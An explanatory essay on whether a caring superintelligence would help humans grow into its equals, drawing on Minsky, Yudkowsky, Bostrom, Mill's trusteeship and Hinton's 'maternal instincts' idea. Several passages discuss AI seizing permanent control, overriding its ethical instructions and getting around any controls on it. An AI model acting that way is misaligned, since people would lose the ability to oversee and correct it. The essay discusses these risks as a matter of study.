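# Would a caring superintelligence help humans become its equals?

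## What the test asks

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Much of the writing about such a system is about whether people could survive it. A smaller body of work is about what the AI's goodwill would consist of if people did survive and it meant them well. One proposal is a test based on the claim that a superintelligence that cares about people will help them grow until they share in the large decisions about civilization's future. It could do this by teaching them, altering their brains or moving their minds onto computers. Under this proposal, an AI that only keeps people safe and comfortable fails the test because it treats them as pets.

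Two imagined futures show what the test is meant to detect. In both, a superintelligence runs the economy and the defenses, nobody is poor, and people live as long as they like. In the first future, people stay as they are. They raise families, play games and write novels. When someone asks why the AI is taking Mercury apart for materials, it gives a patient, truthful answer, simplified about as much as a parent would simplify a mortgage for a six-year-old. In the second future, the AI also teaches people and offers them ways to think better. Over decades or centuries, they learn to follow the full argument about Mercury, then to find mistakes in it, and eventually they have a real say in what is done.

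By stipulation, the two futures are equally safe and pleasant. This is unrealistic, since making minds more powerful could well be dangerous, but it means that someone who prefers the second future can't be objecting to suffering or risk in the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised both possibilities in one sentence of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), writing that a superintelligence could create opportunities for people to "vastly increase our own intellectual and emotional capabilities" and could help them build an appealing world of games, relationships and personal growth. A paragraph later he warned of a "false utopia", which people might now judge desirable but which has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. The argument is more or less about whether the first future is a false utopia.

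### Minsky's pets

The comparison with pets goes back at least to 1970, when *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, told Darrach, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Minsky's remark about pets comes at the end of the article's discussion of control. Darrach had described officials handing economic planning and military strategy to computers, a little at a time, for the sake of speed and efficiency. Unplugging the machines would then be no remedy, because Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply. Even without malice, a computer able to write its own programs might write one that overrode its ethical instructions. Minsky thought that once computers had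 control, people might never get it back, and would be lucky to become pets.

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lives* piece on Minsky quotes his lines about lost control and about pets but omits the sentence between them, in which he said that people would survive at the machines' "sufferance". The complaint in that sentence is about power, and kind treatment wouldn't resolve it, since a well-treated pet also lives at someone's sufferance. Darrach next reports a different worry from Minsky's colleagues, that even without a catastrophe, a machine more intelligent than people would severely shock their sense of their own worth. Better treatment wouldn't obviously fix that either.

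The article's timeline proved wrong. It quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. But the worry it raised persists. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big labs, who expected the permanent disempowerment of humanity under a hopefully benevolent AI and thought it much better than everyone dying. She adds that many people in San Francisco count yielding control to such an AI among the better outcomes. Her evidence is limited to one unnamed insider and three weeks in the city, but some people close to the technology evidently take the first future seriously as a possible outcome.

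### Superintelligence, stewards and uplift

Definitions of superintelligence differ in their details. Bostrom defines it as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, and he counts wisdom and social skills as well as creativity in science. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), a statement from Microsoft's AI division, describes it as far beyond artificial general intelligence, which matches human performance at all tasks. In Asia Times, a signatory of an October 2025 statement against superintelligence research describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

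Bostrom's word "wisdom" matters here. If the AI is better only at science and planning, people may still have better judgment about what to aim for, and so could contribute to shared decisions from the first day. If the AI is also wiser, there has to be some reason for giving people a share in decisions other than making the decisions better.

An aligned AI has goals that are good for people by standards they would accept on reflection. People can disagree about what those standards would be. If people who thought carefully would insist on growing, then an AI that keeps them comfortable forever isn't fully aligned, and the first future has a fault that its inhabitants may never notice.

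A steward is a superintelligence that holds power over humanity's affairs and uses it for humanity's good. An AI can be aligned without being a steward; it might only answer questions. Both futures begin with a steward, and people might get one without choosing it. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival and could thwart any attempt to stop it from pursuing its top goal. In the first future, humans never come near the AI in ability or power, a state called permanent asymmetry. In the second, people come to share in steering, which means having a real effect on the large decisions that set civilization's course.

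Uplift means raising people's cognitive abilities, and it has four main routes. Education, including tutoring by AI, works with the brain a person already has. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) expected it to help only up to a point, because even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as quickly as everyone else. Biological enhancement would change brain tissue or the genes that shape it. Brain-computer links would attach new hardware to a living brain, perhaps, as Minsky imagined, through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves. Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, would run a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer, so that the model thinks and acts as that brain would.

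By the time he wrote that essay, Minsky no longer saw much sense in talking of people and machines as "us" and "them". He expected people to use their own engineering to replace every part of the body and brain until they became machines. The test concerns a more awkward case, in which a superintelligence exists before people have done this, and they need its help, or at least its permission.

### Four kinds of parity

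Parity is rough equality with the AI, and there are at least four kinds. Parity in ability means being about as good as the AI at the tasks. Parity in understanding means being able to follow and judge the reasons for a decision. Parity in power means having a similar capacity to bring about or block outcomes. Parity in standing means counting as an equal whose consent and objections the other party has to respect.

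A retired nurse who needs surgery for a failing heart valve is not her surgeon's equal in ability, because she couldn't perform the operation. But she understands the plan well enough to ask why he prefers a mechanical valve to a tissue one, and to judge whether his answer is good. She can stop the operation by refusing beforehand, but not once she is under anesthetic and depends on him for her life. Her standing is the same throughout, because he must keep to what she agreed to, and she or her family can take him to court if he doesn't.

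The court matters because it is stronger than the surgeon. Nothing is stronger than a steward with no rival, so a person's standing would last only as long as the steward honored it. A steward could easily give everyone a vote tomorrow without raising anyone's intelligence, then ignore the result the day after. An upload could also think as well as the AI yet lack equal standing because it belongs to a company.

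"Becoming its equals" therefore covers several ambitions, and some of the disagreement about it is only apparent. People who call parity impossible tend to mean parity in ability. They could be right, and so could people who call it unnecessary, who tend to mean that a say in decisions doesn't depend on ability.

The gap between humans and a superintelligence looks greatest in ability. Minsky noted that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, and calculated that half a minute might seem as long as a year to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. But people may be able to partly control how large the gap becomes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets,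 with safeguards in place before each increase. If labs kept to such an agreement, humans would need less uplift to become its equals.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

The claim that a caring AI would help people grow is easy to confuse with its converse, that an AI that helps people grow would be a caring one. Some people who like the test want to make a weaker claim than either.

The test could mean that helping people grow is necessary for care, so that an AI that could help them grow and never does so fails to care for them, whatever else it provides. The comparison with pets suggests this reading, and a single caring AI with a good reason to withhold growth would refute it. The test could also mean that helping people grow is sufficient to prove care. A single uncaring AI that helped people for its own reasons would refute that, and such an AI is easy to imagine. It might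 want cleverer human workers, or want people's trust while it was still weak enough to need it.

The evidential reading is the more modest claim that a caring AI is more likely to help people grow than an uncaring one. If C is "the AI cares" and G is "it helps people grow", this means P(G | C) is greater than P(G | not C). By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the AI help should multiply the prior odds that it cares by the ratio of those two probabilities. If the odds start even, and a caring AI would help with probability 0.8 and an uncaring one with probability 0.4, seeing help moves the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 percent. Seeing no help moves them to 0.2 to 0.6, which is 1 to 3, or 25 percent.

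These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI failing the test can be more informative than an AI passing it. The stronger readings are the limiting cases. If helping is necessary for caring, P(G | C) is 1, and a failure to help rules out care. If helping is sufficient, P(G | not C) is 0, and help establishes care.

During the first decade, a steward that will say "not yet" for ten years behaves the same as one that will say it for ten thousand. Anyone who holds the necessity reading therefore needs to explain when waiting becomes refusal.

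### Offering, permitting and imposing

"Helping" also needs defining. A steward permits growth if it doesn't stop people from achieving it on their own. It offers growth if it develops the means, explains them honestly and lets people refuse. It imposes growth if it changes people who haven't agreed. Bostrom wrote of "opportunities" and of an "option to upload ourselves", phrases that describe offering growth.

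These are not sharply distinct. Permission is of little use if the AI does all the science and no human could develop a brain implant unaided. An offer can become pressure, because once most people have accepted, those who declined may no longer be able to follow public arguments and may have less say as a result.

Many people might decline enhancement. When Minsky tried out the ideas in his 1994 essay on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. Those polls were informal and concerned longevity rather than intelligence, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone would accept. A population that had turned down a sincere offer would look much like the population of the first future, so a fair test would have to consider what the AI made available as well as how people turned out.

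### The positions

Six positions come up repeatedly, and a person can hold several of them at once.

- Growth is what care requires, a view close to that of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) finds it obvious that the human citizens of a fictional society run by superintelligent Minds ought to grow into Minds themselves.
- A permanent gap is acceptable, because if the lives people lead under a kind steward are good enough, it doesn't matter that they never come near it in ability or power.
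- Rule by a superior is wrong however kind the superior is, because people who live under a power that could interfere with them at will are unfree even if it never does.
- Parity is impossible, at least in ability, because an AI that keeps improving will outrun anything that uplift can do for a human mind.
- Parity is unnecessary, because people can help steer by setting aims, voting or refusing, without matching the intelligence that carries the decisions out.
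- Growth should wait for safety, because a mind with vastly increased powers and ordinary human faults could do enormous harm, and a caring AI might hold enhancement back until it knew how to prevent that.

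## The case that a caring superintelligence would help people grow

Yudkowsky's view that people ought to grow into greater minds came from his criticism of Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels about a utopia called the Culture. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he asked what was wrong with that utopia. Its citizens are rich and healthy, and superintelligent Minds run their ships and cities. The citizens live for about four hundred years without getting any smarter, then choose to die. Yudkowsky suspected that the lack of growth and the choice to die were connected.

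### The trouble with Aslan

A citizen of the Culture who wants something asks a Mind for it, so she has little use for abilities of her own. She can play very complicated games, but they have no lasting consequences. Yudkowsky disliked this, but he thought the main problem was the Minds themselves, and he used Narnia to explain why. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children go to war against the White Witch. The lion Aslan musters the army before the children arrive, then defeats the Witch himself. In Yudkowsky's telling, the children hardly affect the outcome.

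Yudkowsky thought the Culture's Minds would be a problem even if they were forbidden to interfere with people without consent, a rule that an admirer of the Culture might propose if they saw meddling as the real problem. He asked readers to imagine two worlds with the same technology, lifespans, wealth and freedom, only one of which has Minds. He suggested that they would prefer the world without Minds, where people are still the main characters.

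He wanted people now alive to become greater minds themselves, at "some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", and then to decide what sort of galaxy to make. He didn't rule out ever creating greater minds. People born later could start out as Minds, or could be people who, by temperament, wouldn't object to living beneath one.

"Eudaimonic" comes from the Greek *eudaimonia*, which refers to a life going well and not just to feelings of pleasure, according to *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky's summary of his posts on what makes a future worth living in, says that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence. A chemistry teacher whose mind improved a little every year might finally understand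 a reaction she had taught by rote, get bored with it, and move on to something harder. If she became a thousand times smarter overnight, her work and her friendships might all seem childish before she could decide which to keep. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the right speed, which presumably differs from person to person.

Something has to keep people safe while they grow. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to be a powerful optimizer that isn't a person and has no experiences. He thought an AI that models people in enough detail might accidentally create conscious simulations of them, so its designers would need a reliable way to tell which computations aren't people. He guessed that building one AI that isn't a person would be easier than finding that general test. He also thought that creating a new kind of sentient mind was a huge, irreversible act, and that a few designers had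 no right to decide for everyone that humanity should hand its future to a successor. "Care" here has to refer to what the AI aims at and does, since the AI would have no feelings.

It isn't obvious why making the AI unconscious would help, since an unconscious AI that solved people's biggest problems for them would leave them just as idle. *31 Laws of Fun* argues that the AI should also keep out of people's lives. The world could run on stable rules that are the same for everyone, with most of the work of making it a good place going into choosing those rules at the start. Nobody feels upstaged by gravity, but people might find it harder to think of an AI that way if they knew it could step in whenever it liked.

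Yudkowsky also rejected invented roles. In the novels, the Culture's people justify their easy lives by helping less advanced civilizations, but the Minds could do that better and faster. And if rescuing victims is what gives life its purpose, that purpose is lost once nobody needs rescuing. He thought a life either had to be good enough to need no such justification, or had to change.

### What a permanent ban would cost

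Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a fuller case against giving up on greater minds in *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far From Sufficient* (2022). He pointed out that people have fewer than ten slots of working memory, and his default guess was that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse than one that used it well. He also put odds of 4 to 1 on aliens, or an AI they had built, eventually overpowering humanity if it never built a superintelligence. He called his numbers off-the-cuff, and the odds about aliens are hard to check, but the point about working memory doesn't depend on them.

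Soares hoped that people's values would mature and that their children would have goals he would find baffling. He thought that holding human intelligence near its present level would close off most of what there is to explore. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) makes the related but more general point that the future could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what is possible.

But Soares found it entirely plausible that an aligned superintelligence would put up some guardrails and hand many choices back to people, including choices about what kinds of minds to build or become. In that future, ordinary humans would have a large say before anyone had enhanced them.

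### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the case goes roughly like this:

1. A good life for someone with a human temperament includes making choices that have real effects.
2. Vastly more capable minds, acting in the same arena, take those effects away, however kind they are.
3. Banning such minds forever would sacrifice too much, and invented roles wouldn't replace what people had lost.
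4. Growing into greater minds, at a speed they can absorb, would give people back real choices and would be good for most of them.
5. A superintelligence could make this growth possible without taking the leading role itself.
6. A superintelligence that cares about people wants their lives to go well.

So, unless something outweighs the benefit, a caring superintelligence would offer people the chance to grow.

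The premise about care goes beyond Yudkowsky's essay. He was addressing people who might build a superintelligence, and his conclusion was about what they should make. The premise about feasibility is mostly an engineering question. The other premises depend on what makes a life go well, and people can test them against lives they know.

### Being needed, being the best and getting better

Yudkowsky wrote that the humans in the Culture "need to be needed". If he meant this literally, growth wouldn't help much. Julian Morrison, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that the Minds are hardly better off than the humans, since a citizen who became one could expect to be "a celestial truck driver" or to tinker at the edges of other people's civilizations. When a steward can already do everything, an extra Mind is as dispensable as an extra human. Someone who thinks that people must be needed should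 therefore want the steward to do less, whether or not humans become more intelligent.

Having real effects is a much easier condition to meet. A couple who adopt a child change that child's life enormously, even if many other couples would have done it just as well. They can do this under a steward too, as long as it lets them raise the child themselves.

Being the best doesn't seem necessary either. Physicists went on doing physics while Einstein was alive, and, as another commenter noted, people still hold chess competitions although computers play far better. If being the best did matter, growth would be a poor remedy, because people who all improve at the same rate keep the same rank. Yudkowsky did think that comparison with abler people already does harm. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he observed that human ancestors lived in bands of around fifty, whereas few people now get a chance to be the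 best at anything. But his remedy for superintelligence was to keep it at a distance from people. He thought far greater minds probably already existed somewhere in a vast universe, and this didn't trouble him.

Still, Einstein is an imperfect comparison. His time was limited, so he left most of physics to other people. One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* argued that people would always have something useful to do, since both sides can gain from trade even when one is worse at every job. Another replied that this fails if the materials that sustain a human could support a second Mind. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. A Mind and a human could together produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Living alongside geniuses is tolerable partly because they are few and busy.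 A superintelligence that could copy itself might do everything unless it chose to leave some work for others.

A person's own growth is a more plausible source of meaning in life. A woman who takes up the cello at fifty and can play a Bach suite at fifty-six has gained something, and she doesn't lose it when she hears a professional. Her lessons are useful because her teacher plays far better than she does. This undermines the claim that greater minds take meaning away. If growth is what matters, the Culture's fault is that its citizens stay the same for four hundred years, and the Minds are to blame only for failing to help them grow.

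The wrong sort of help could spoil it, though. Yudkowsky warned that an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it, and that telling people truths they haven't worked out themselves isn't always a favor. If a steward offered the cellist perfect technique through a brain implant, she might wonder why she was still practicing scales.

It also matters who decides what happens to the galaxy. Most people have little influence over large decisions now. Yudkowsky contrasted the ancestral band, whose members had some real control over its politics, with modern states, where almost nobody could argue Congress out of a bad decision. Under a steward, a typical voter might have about as much say over the dismantling of Mercury as she now has over interest rates. She would still lose something, because a human sets the rates today, and she could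 in principle be that human.

How many people would mind being overshadowed is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky cited no study when he asserted that most people dislike it. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the posts only stated Yudkowsky's intuitions, which seemed to differ from most people's, and asked what the point was of "just hearing his wish lists". Yudkowsky replied that on questions of basic preference he didn't know what an argument could be, beyond sharing the images that evoke the preference. That's reasonable, but the images don't evoke the same preference in everyone. One reader answered the question about staying the main characters with "I do not care, as long as story continues."

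A steward might also change people so that being outclassed no longer bothered them. *31 Laws of Fun* lists this as an alternative to keeping greater minds at a distance, but warns that changing minds is much riskier than changing their surroundings, and advises small cognitive changes over big ones. The warning also applies to uplift, since making someone a thousand times smarter would be a very big cognitive change. It seems to favor starting with education and going slowly. Still, a defender of growth can argue that greater intelligence, unlike the removal of resentment, lets a person do more.

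### Whether greater abilities would be good for the people who gained them

None of this shows that people would be better off with much greater minds. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) gives the most careful argument that they would be. Bostrom defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology, and he considered three capacities: staying healthy, thinking, and feeling. He argued that some posthuman lives would be very good and, separately, that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. The second claim needs its own argument because a life can be excellent without being an improvement for the person who would have to change to live it. Bostrom set aside cost, danger and effects on society, so his conclusion is only about the benefit to the person.

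For intelligence, he relied on the judgment of people who already have a lot of it. He observed that musically gifted people seem at least as keen to become more musical as people with no ear for music. To rule out fame and money as the reason, he imagined people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints, and guessed that the gifted would still work at least as hard on their abilities as the less gifted. An extra hundred dollars means less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but extra ability doesn't seem to lose its value in the same way. So it would be odd if more ability stopped being valuable exactly at the top of the present human range.

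Bostrom admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and that people who become very good at something may have wanted it unusually badly from the start. If so, their eagerness is weaker evidence of what everyone else would gain. Applying the evidence beyond the human range is also an extrapolation, though a natural one. A second argument doesn't rely on gifted people. Posthumans would have vastly more ways of living open to them than humans do, so it would be surprising if all the best ones were among those open to humans. Bostrom compared humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. The tribe has reason to expect valuable things beyond the mountains before anyone has gone to look. The same reasoning suggests that there are also terrible things there, and Bostrom agreed that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

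He also asked why people call it a misfortune when a child fails to develop adult abilities. If humans normally went on to develop posthuman abilities, he argued, people would see stopping at the current adult level as a misfortune too. This makes a population that stays comfortable but unenhanced forever look worse than it does at first, because people in it may not be able to tell what they are missing, much as a young child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

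Bostrom argued that if old challenges became trivial for posthumans, harder ones would replace them. He added that within the human range, abler people seem to find more projects worth pursuing. But he assumed that posthumans would have opportunities broadly like those society gives humans now. A steward that had already settled every large question might not leave such opportunities, so his argument supports growth most strongly when the steward leaves people something to do with their greater abilities.

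### People who would rather not grow

Bostrom said "most" people because he allowed for exceptions. In his example, Mr. Bloggs is so committed to his wife that he would never go against her most central wishes, including her wish that he not become posthuman. Enhancement might give him a longer life and a better understanding of the world, but still be bad for him overall. It could also be bad for him if he had a firm and well-considered wish of his own not to become posthuman.

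Not every refusal is so well considered. Bostrom cited a poll in which only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But 64 percent said living that long would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly and avoid alcohol, smoking and stress. More people said yes when the question included unpleasant conditions, perhaps because it sounded more like a real choice. Like Minsky's informal polls, this one was about lifespan, but it suggests that a steward shouldn't treat a first "no" as final. It could ask again in twenty years, or let people try a small and reversible change. But it would have to ask rarely enough that people who keep refusing are still left alone.

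If the premises hold, a steward that prevents a willing person from growing takes something valuable from her, even if she is safe and comfortable, and it needs a reason strong enough to justify the loss. Danger to other people might be such a reason, for instance if someone wanted to race far ahead of everyone else. The argument doesn't require anyone to accept enhancement. It starts from the value of making choices that have real effects, and enhancing someone against their will would override one of the largest choices they will ever make.

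## When care for a dependent should aim at independence

Parents and teachers usually think they have done well when nobody needs them anymore. A father who still cuts up his healthy twenty-year-old son's food is making a mistake, even if he does it lovingly. If all good care aimed at independence, a steward that kept people dependent forever would be failing them even if they were happy. But some people never stop needing care, and those who look after them don't seem to be doing it badly.

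### Holding a child's future in trust

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked what adults owe to the person a child will become. Everyone has the right not to be assaulted, but only people who can choose a religion have the right to practice the one they choose. Feinberg argued that children have adult rights like the second "in trust". A two-month-old can't walk down a public sidewalk, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. Parents who deny a child an education may likewise settle how she will live before she can decide for herself.

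Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs may be too easy. Doing so is an assault on the baby she is now, as Millum (2014) pointed out in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, and it would be wrong even if she were never going to walk. It also destroys a capacity, whereas most disputes about upbringing are about skills and options. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible, and sometimes only that "key options" should stay open, but his argument gives no way to tell which options are key.

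Millum also objected that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may borrow it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. So a child's future right to make certain choices doesn't prove that it's wrong for others to make them for her in the meantime. Millum found it plausible that children have a right to a reasonable range of skills and options, but thought this right needed a different justification.

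Adults living under a steward differ from Feinberg's child in two ways. They already have the rights of adults, which the steward must honor now. And a child who gets food, protection and company will normally grow up, but these won't turn anyone into a posthuman. Feinberg's idea therefore supports a ban on closing off growth, for instance by breeding curiosity out of the next generation, more than it supports a duty to supply brain implants.

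### Care and respect

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) distinguished caring about a friend, which involves wanting things to go well for the friend's sake, from merely wanting the friend's welfare to be high. John Stuart Mill had observed that people can come to want money for itself, after long associating it with the things it buys. Darwall thought that someone could come to want another person's welfare in the same way, without any concern for the person. An AI trained to raise some measure of human welfare might also want the welfare without caring about the people. It might be content to replace the people it looks after with others who were easier to please.

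On Darwall's theory, something is good for a person if someone who cared about him ought to want it for him. Darwall imagined a novelist who believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends could agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether this pleasant mistake is good for him. Likewise, people who disagree about whether a contented life without growth is good enough may agree on all the other facts. A superintelligence could know everything about human happiness and still have to judge whether such a life is good enough, and its intelligence wouldn't guarantee that it judged as people would on reflection.

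Care in this sense aims at independence only when independence would be good for the person. Darwall's account of respect is more demanding. When a toddler refuses to eat his broccoli, his refusal matters to his parents only as a sign that eating it would upset him. Once he is a competent adult, his refusal counts in its own right, even if the broccoli would do him good. Parents who still consider only his welfare are paternalistic.

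Respect seems to give adults a say in their own lives before any uplift, though a steward might reply that a forty-year-old is a toddler compared with a superintelligence. Parents can overrule a toddler because he can't yet run his own life, and being cleverer than him isn't enough. A woman whose mother is a brilliant doctor can still refuse the treatment her mother recommends.

### Guardians who decide when the ward is ready

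Defenders of empire used to make the steward's reply about whole peoples. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended the freedom of adults to live as they choose, but he excluded children and what he called "backward" societies. He wrote that despotism over such societies was legitimate "provided the end be their improvement" and provided it actually improved them. Once people could improve through persuasion and free discussion, coercing them for their own good was no longer justified. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, so he had its rule over much of India in mind.

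Chiu and Taylor (2011), in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, reconstructed how Mill expected a despot to make his own rule unnecessary. The ruler first teaches obedience and steady work. He then governs by general laws instead of personal orders, so people manage more of their own affairs. Farmers who own their land, or hold it at a fixed rent, learn to plan ahead because they keep whatever they save. Later the ruler invites representatives to advise him, so people get some practice at politics before they have real power. A steward that wanted people to share in governing might follow similar steps.

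It is less clear why a despot would do this. Chiu and Taylor found two answers in Mill. One was competition, since a king who is fighting the local lords may have to give his subjects more power to win. A steward with no rival wouldn't have that incentive. The other was the conscience of the rulers, helped by expert administrators who had little to gain from governing badly. Mill wanted to choose these administrators by competitive examination, but Chiu and Taylor objected that he hadn't shown that clever people would also be good. We could easily make the same mistake about a superintelligence by assuming that its intelligence would make it good.

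The administrators did make serious errors. In Bengal, British officials mistook the zemindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for landowners and gave them the land. The new landlords did nothing to improve their estates, and the farmers couldn't get rid of them. Mill blamed such errors on how hard ordinary minds find it to imagine an unfamiliar society. A superintelligence might not have that difficulty. But Mill also thought that foreign rulers "do not feel with the people", and more intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix that.

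After the First World War, the victors wrote a similar idea into international law. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations covered former German and Ottoman territories whose peoples it described as "not yet able to stand by themselves". It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and gave "advanced nations" the job of tutoring them. The terms depended on a people's supposed stage of development. Some former Ottoman communities would receive advice and assistance until they could stand alone. For Central Africa, the article banned abuses such as the slave trade but didn't mention independence. The governing power could run South West Africa as part of its own territory.

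Each governing power had to send the League an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. But Article 22 gave the inhabitants no way to decide that they were ready for independence. Iraq became independent in 1932, as the League of Nations recalled in its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946). South West Africa, now Namibia, did not become independent until 1990.

The Charter of the United Nations went further in 1945. Article 76 made self-government or independence a goal for every territory in the new trusteeship system, and required attention to the "freely expressed wishes" of the inhabitants. But the goal also depended on what was "appropriate" to each territory's circumstances. Article 79 left the terms of each trusteeship to the states involved, including the one already governing the territory.

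Fifteen years later, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) rejected the readiness test altogether. It stated that having few schools, a weak economy or little political experience "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the remaining territories, "without any conditions or reservations".

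The basic flaw in trusteeship was that the guardian judged when the ward was ready. A colonial government could neglect the schools, then point to the shortage of graduates as proof that the colony couldn't govern itself. It also stood to lose money and prestige by granting independence. A superintelligent steward would likewise control both how fast people learned and what counted as having learned enough. Even if it had nothing to lose and its judgment was honest and correct, people would find it very hard to tell an honest "not yet" from a self-serving one.

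The rule of 1960 doesn't fully apply to a superintelligence. Empires exaggerated or invented the incapacity of the peoples they ruled, whereas a superintelligence would know more than people do. A new state that governed itself badly was also unlikely to destroy everyone else, which a vastly enhanced person might be able to do. Still, Ghana gained the standing of an independent state in 1957 without first having to match Britain's wealth or navy. People could likewise demand authority over their own lives and communities from the day a steward took power, and keep learning afterward. That wouldn't settle who decides what happens to Mercury, since Mercury isn't part of anyone's community.

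### People who will always depend on others

Eva Feder Kittay wrote *Love's Labor* (1999) as a philosopher and as the mother of Sesha, a woman with severe cognitive and physical disabilities who will need help all her life. If care succeeded only when it was no longer needed, decades of devoted care for Sesha would count as a failure. Kittay thought the mistake was to treat the independent adult as the normal case. Everyone begins life dependent, many people end it that way, and someone always has to look after them. She argued that a just society has to support the carers too.

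Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar conclusion in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). People learn to reason for themselves only because others first looked after them, and illness or old age may take that ability away again. MacIntyre thought that communities owe care even to people who can never give anything back. He still wanted parents and teachers to raise children who could judge for themselves, whether or not the adults liked their judgments. When someone can't speak for himself, MacIntyre wanted a friend who knows him well to speak for him.

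Kittay and MacIntyre make it hard to claim that permanent dependence proves a lack of care. But their work doesn't help defend a steward that leaves people as they are. Kittay's chapter about Sesha takes its title from something a longtime caregiver said to her: "Not my way, Sesha. Your way. Slowly." The caregiver was helping Sesha develop, even though living alone was never the goal.

A better criterion for good care is whether it promotes whatever agency the dependent can have and wants. Agency here means being able to form aims and act on them, with help if necessary. A man who is paralyzed from the neck down has very little independence, but he has a lot of agency if he tells his assistants when to get him up, what to cook and where to drive him.

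The words "can have" allow for cases like Sesha's, but they imply a greater duty for a superintelligence than for a human parent. Nobody can blame Kittay for not giving her daughter the ability to speak. But a superintelligence that knew how to do it safely, and had good reason to think Sesha would welcome it, would need to justify not trying. The same applies to abilities that no human has yet.

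Unfortunately, these words also allow the guardian to be the judge again, because someone has to decide what a person is capable of. Doctors once routinely advised parents to put babies with Down syndrome in institutions because they assumed the children would never learn much. Many people with Down syndrome now learn to read. A carer who thinks a person can't do something should usually let her try if failing wouldn't do much harm, and should let someone else check the carer's judgment.

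The steward also partly shapes what people want. People who have grown up in comfort and never met anyone with an enhanced mind may not think to ask for one, but a persuasive steward could just as easily talk them into it. Their wishes are a better guide if they have had honest information and a chance to try a small enhancement first. For people who can't understand the offer, the steward could keep the choice open, as Feinberg would want, or listen to someone who knows them well, as MacIntyre would want.

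### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed giving superintelligent AI "maternal instincts" rather than trying to keep it submissive. This criterion applies directly to such an AI. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan, 2025) reports that he told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that companies wouldn't be able to keep AI submissive, because much smarter systems would find ways around any controls. He said a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

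Hinton explained the idea more fully to Zhao (2025) in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. "We are the babies," he told her, "and the AI is the mother." A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she really cares about it. Most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instincts even if they could, because they know their children would suffer. Hinton expected an AI with similar instincts to keep them even if it could rewrite its own code. He admitted at the conference that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

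Hinton was trying to prevent AI from wiping out humanity, which he thinks has a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening. Permanent dependence on AI would obviously be better than extinction. But his proposal also describes what a caring superintelligence would be like, and he didn't explain what would happen if humans, the baby in his analogy, never grew up.

A baby has only narrow control over its mother. Its crying can get her out of bed at night, but she decides what to do about it. If engineers copied only a mother's response to distress, the AI might try to prevent the frustration that comes with learning. Toddlers fall and cry a lot while learning to walk, and a mother who simply wanted less crying would carry hers everywhere. Real mothers accept the falls because they also want their children to walk. Hinton told Zhao that mothers want the best for their children whatever the children's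 abilities. Kittay would presumably agree, and "the best" could well include growing up, but engineers would have to build that goal into the AI too.

Maternal instincts exist partly because babies grow up. Evolution favored mothers whose babies survived to have babies of their own, and in many mammals a mother's care tapers off once her young can feed themselves. A human mother may come to depend on her children in old age. Her power over them is easier to accept because it doesn't last. An AI mother wouldn't grow frail, and its care wouldn't taper off unless someone designed it to.

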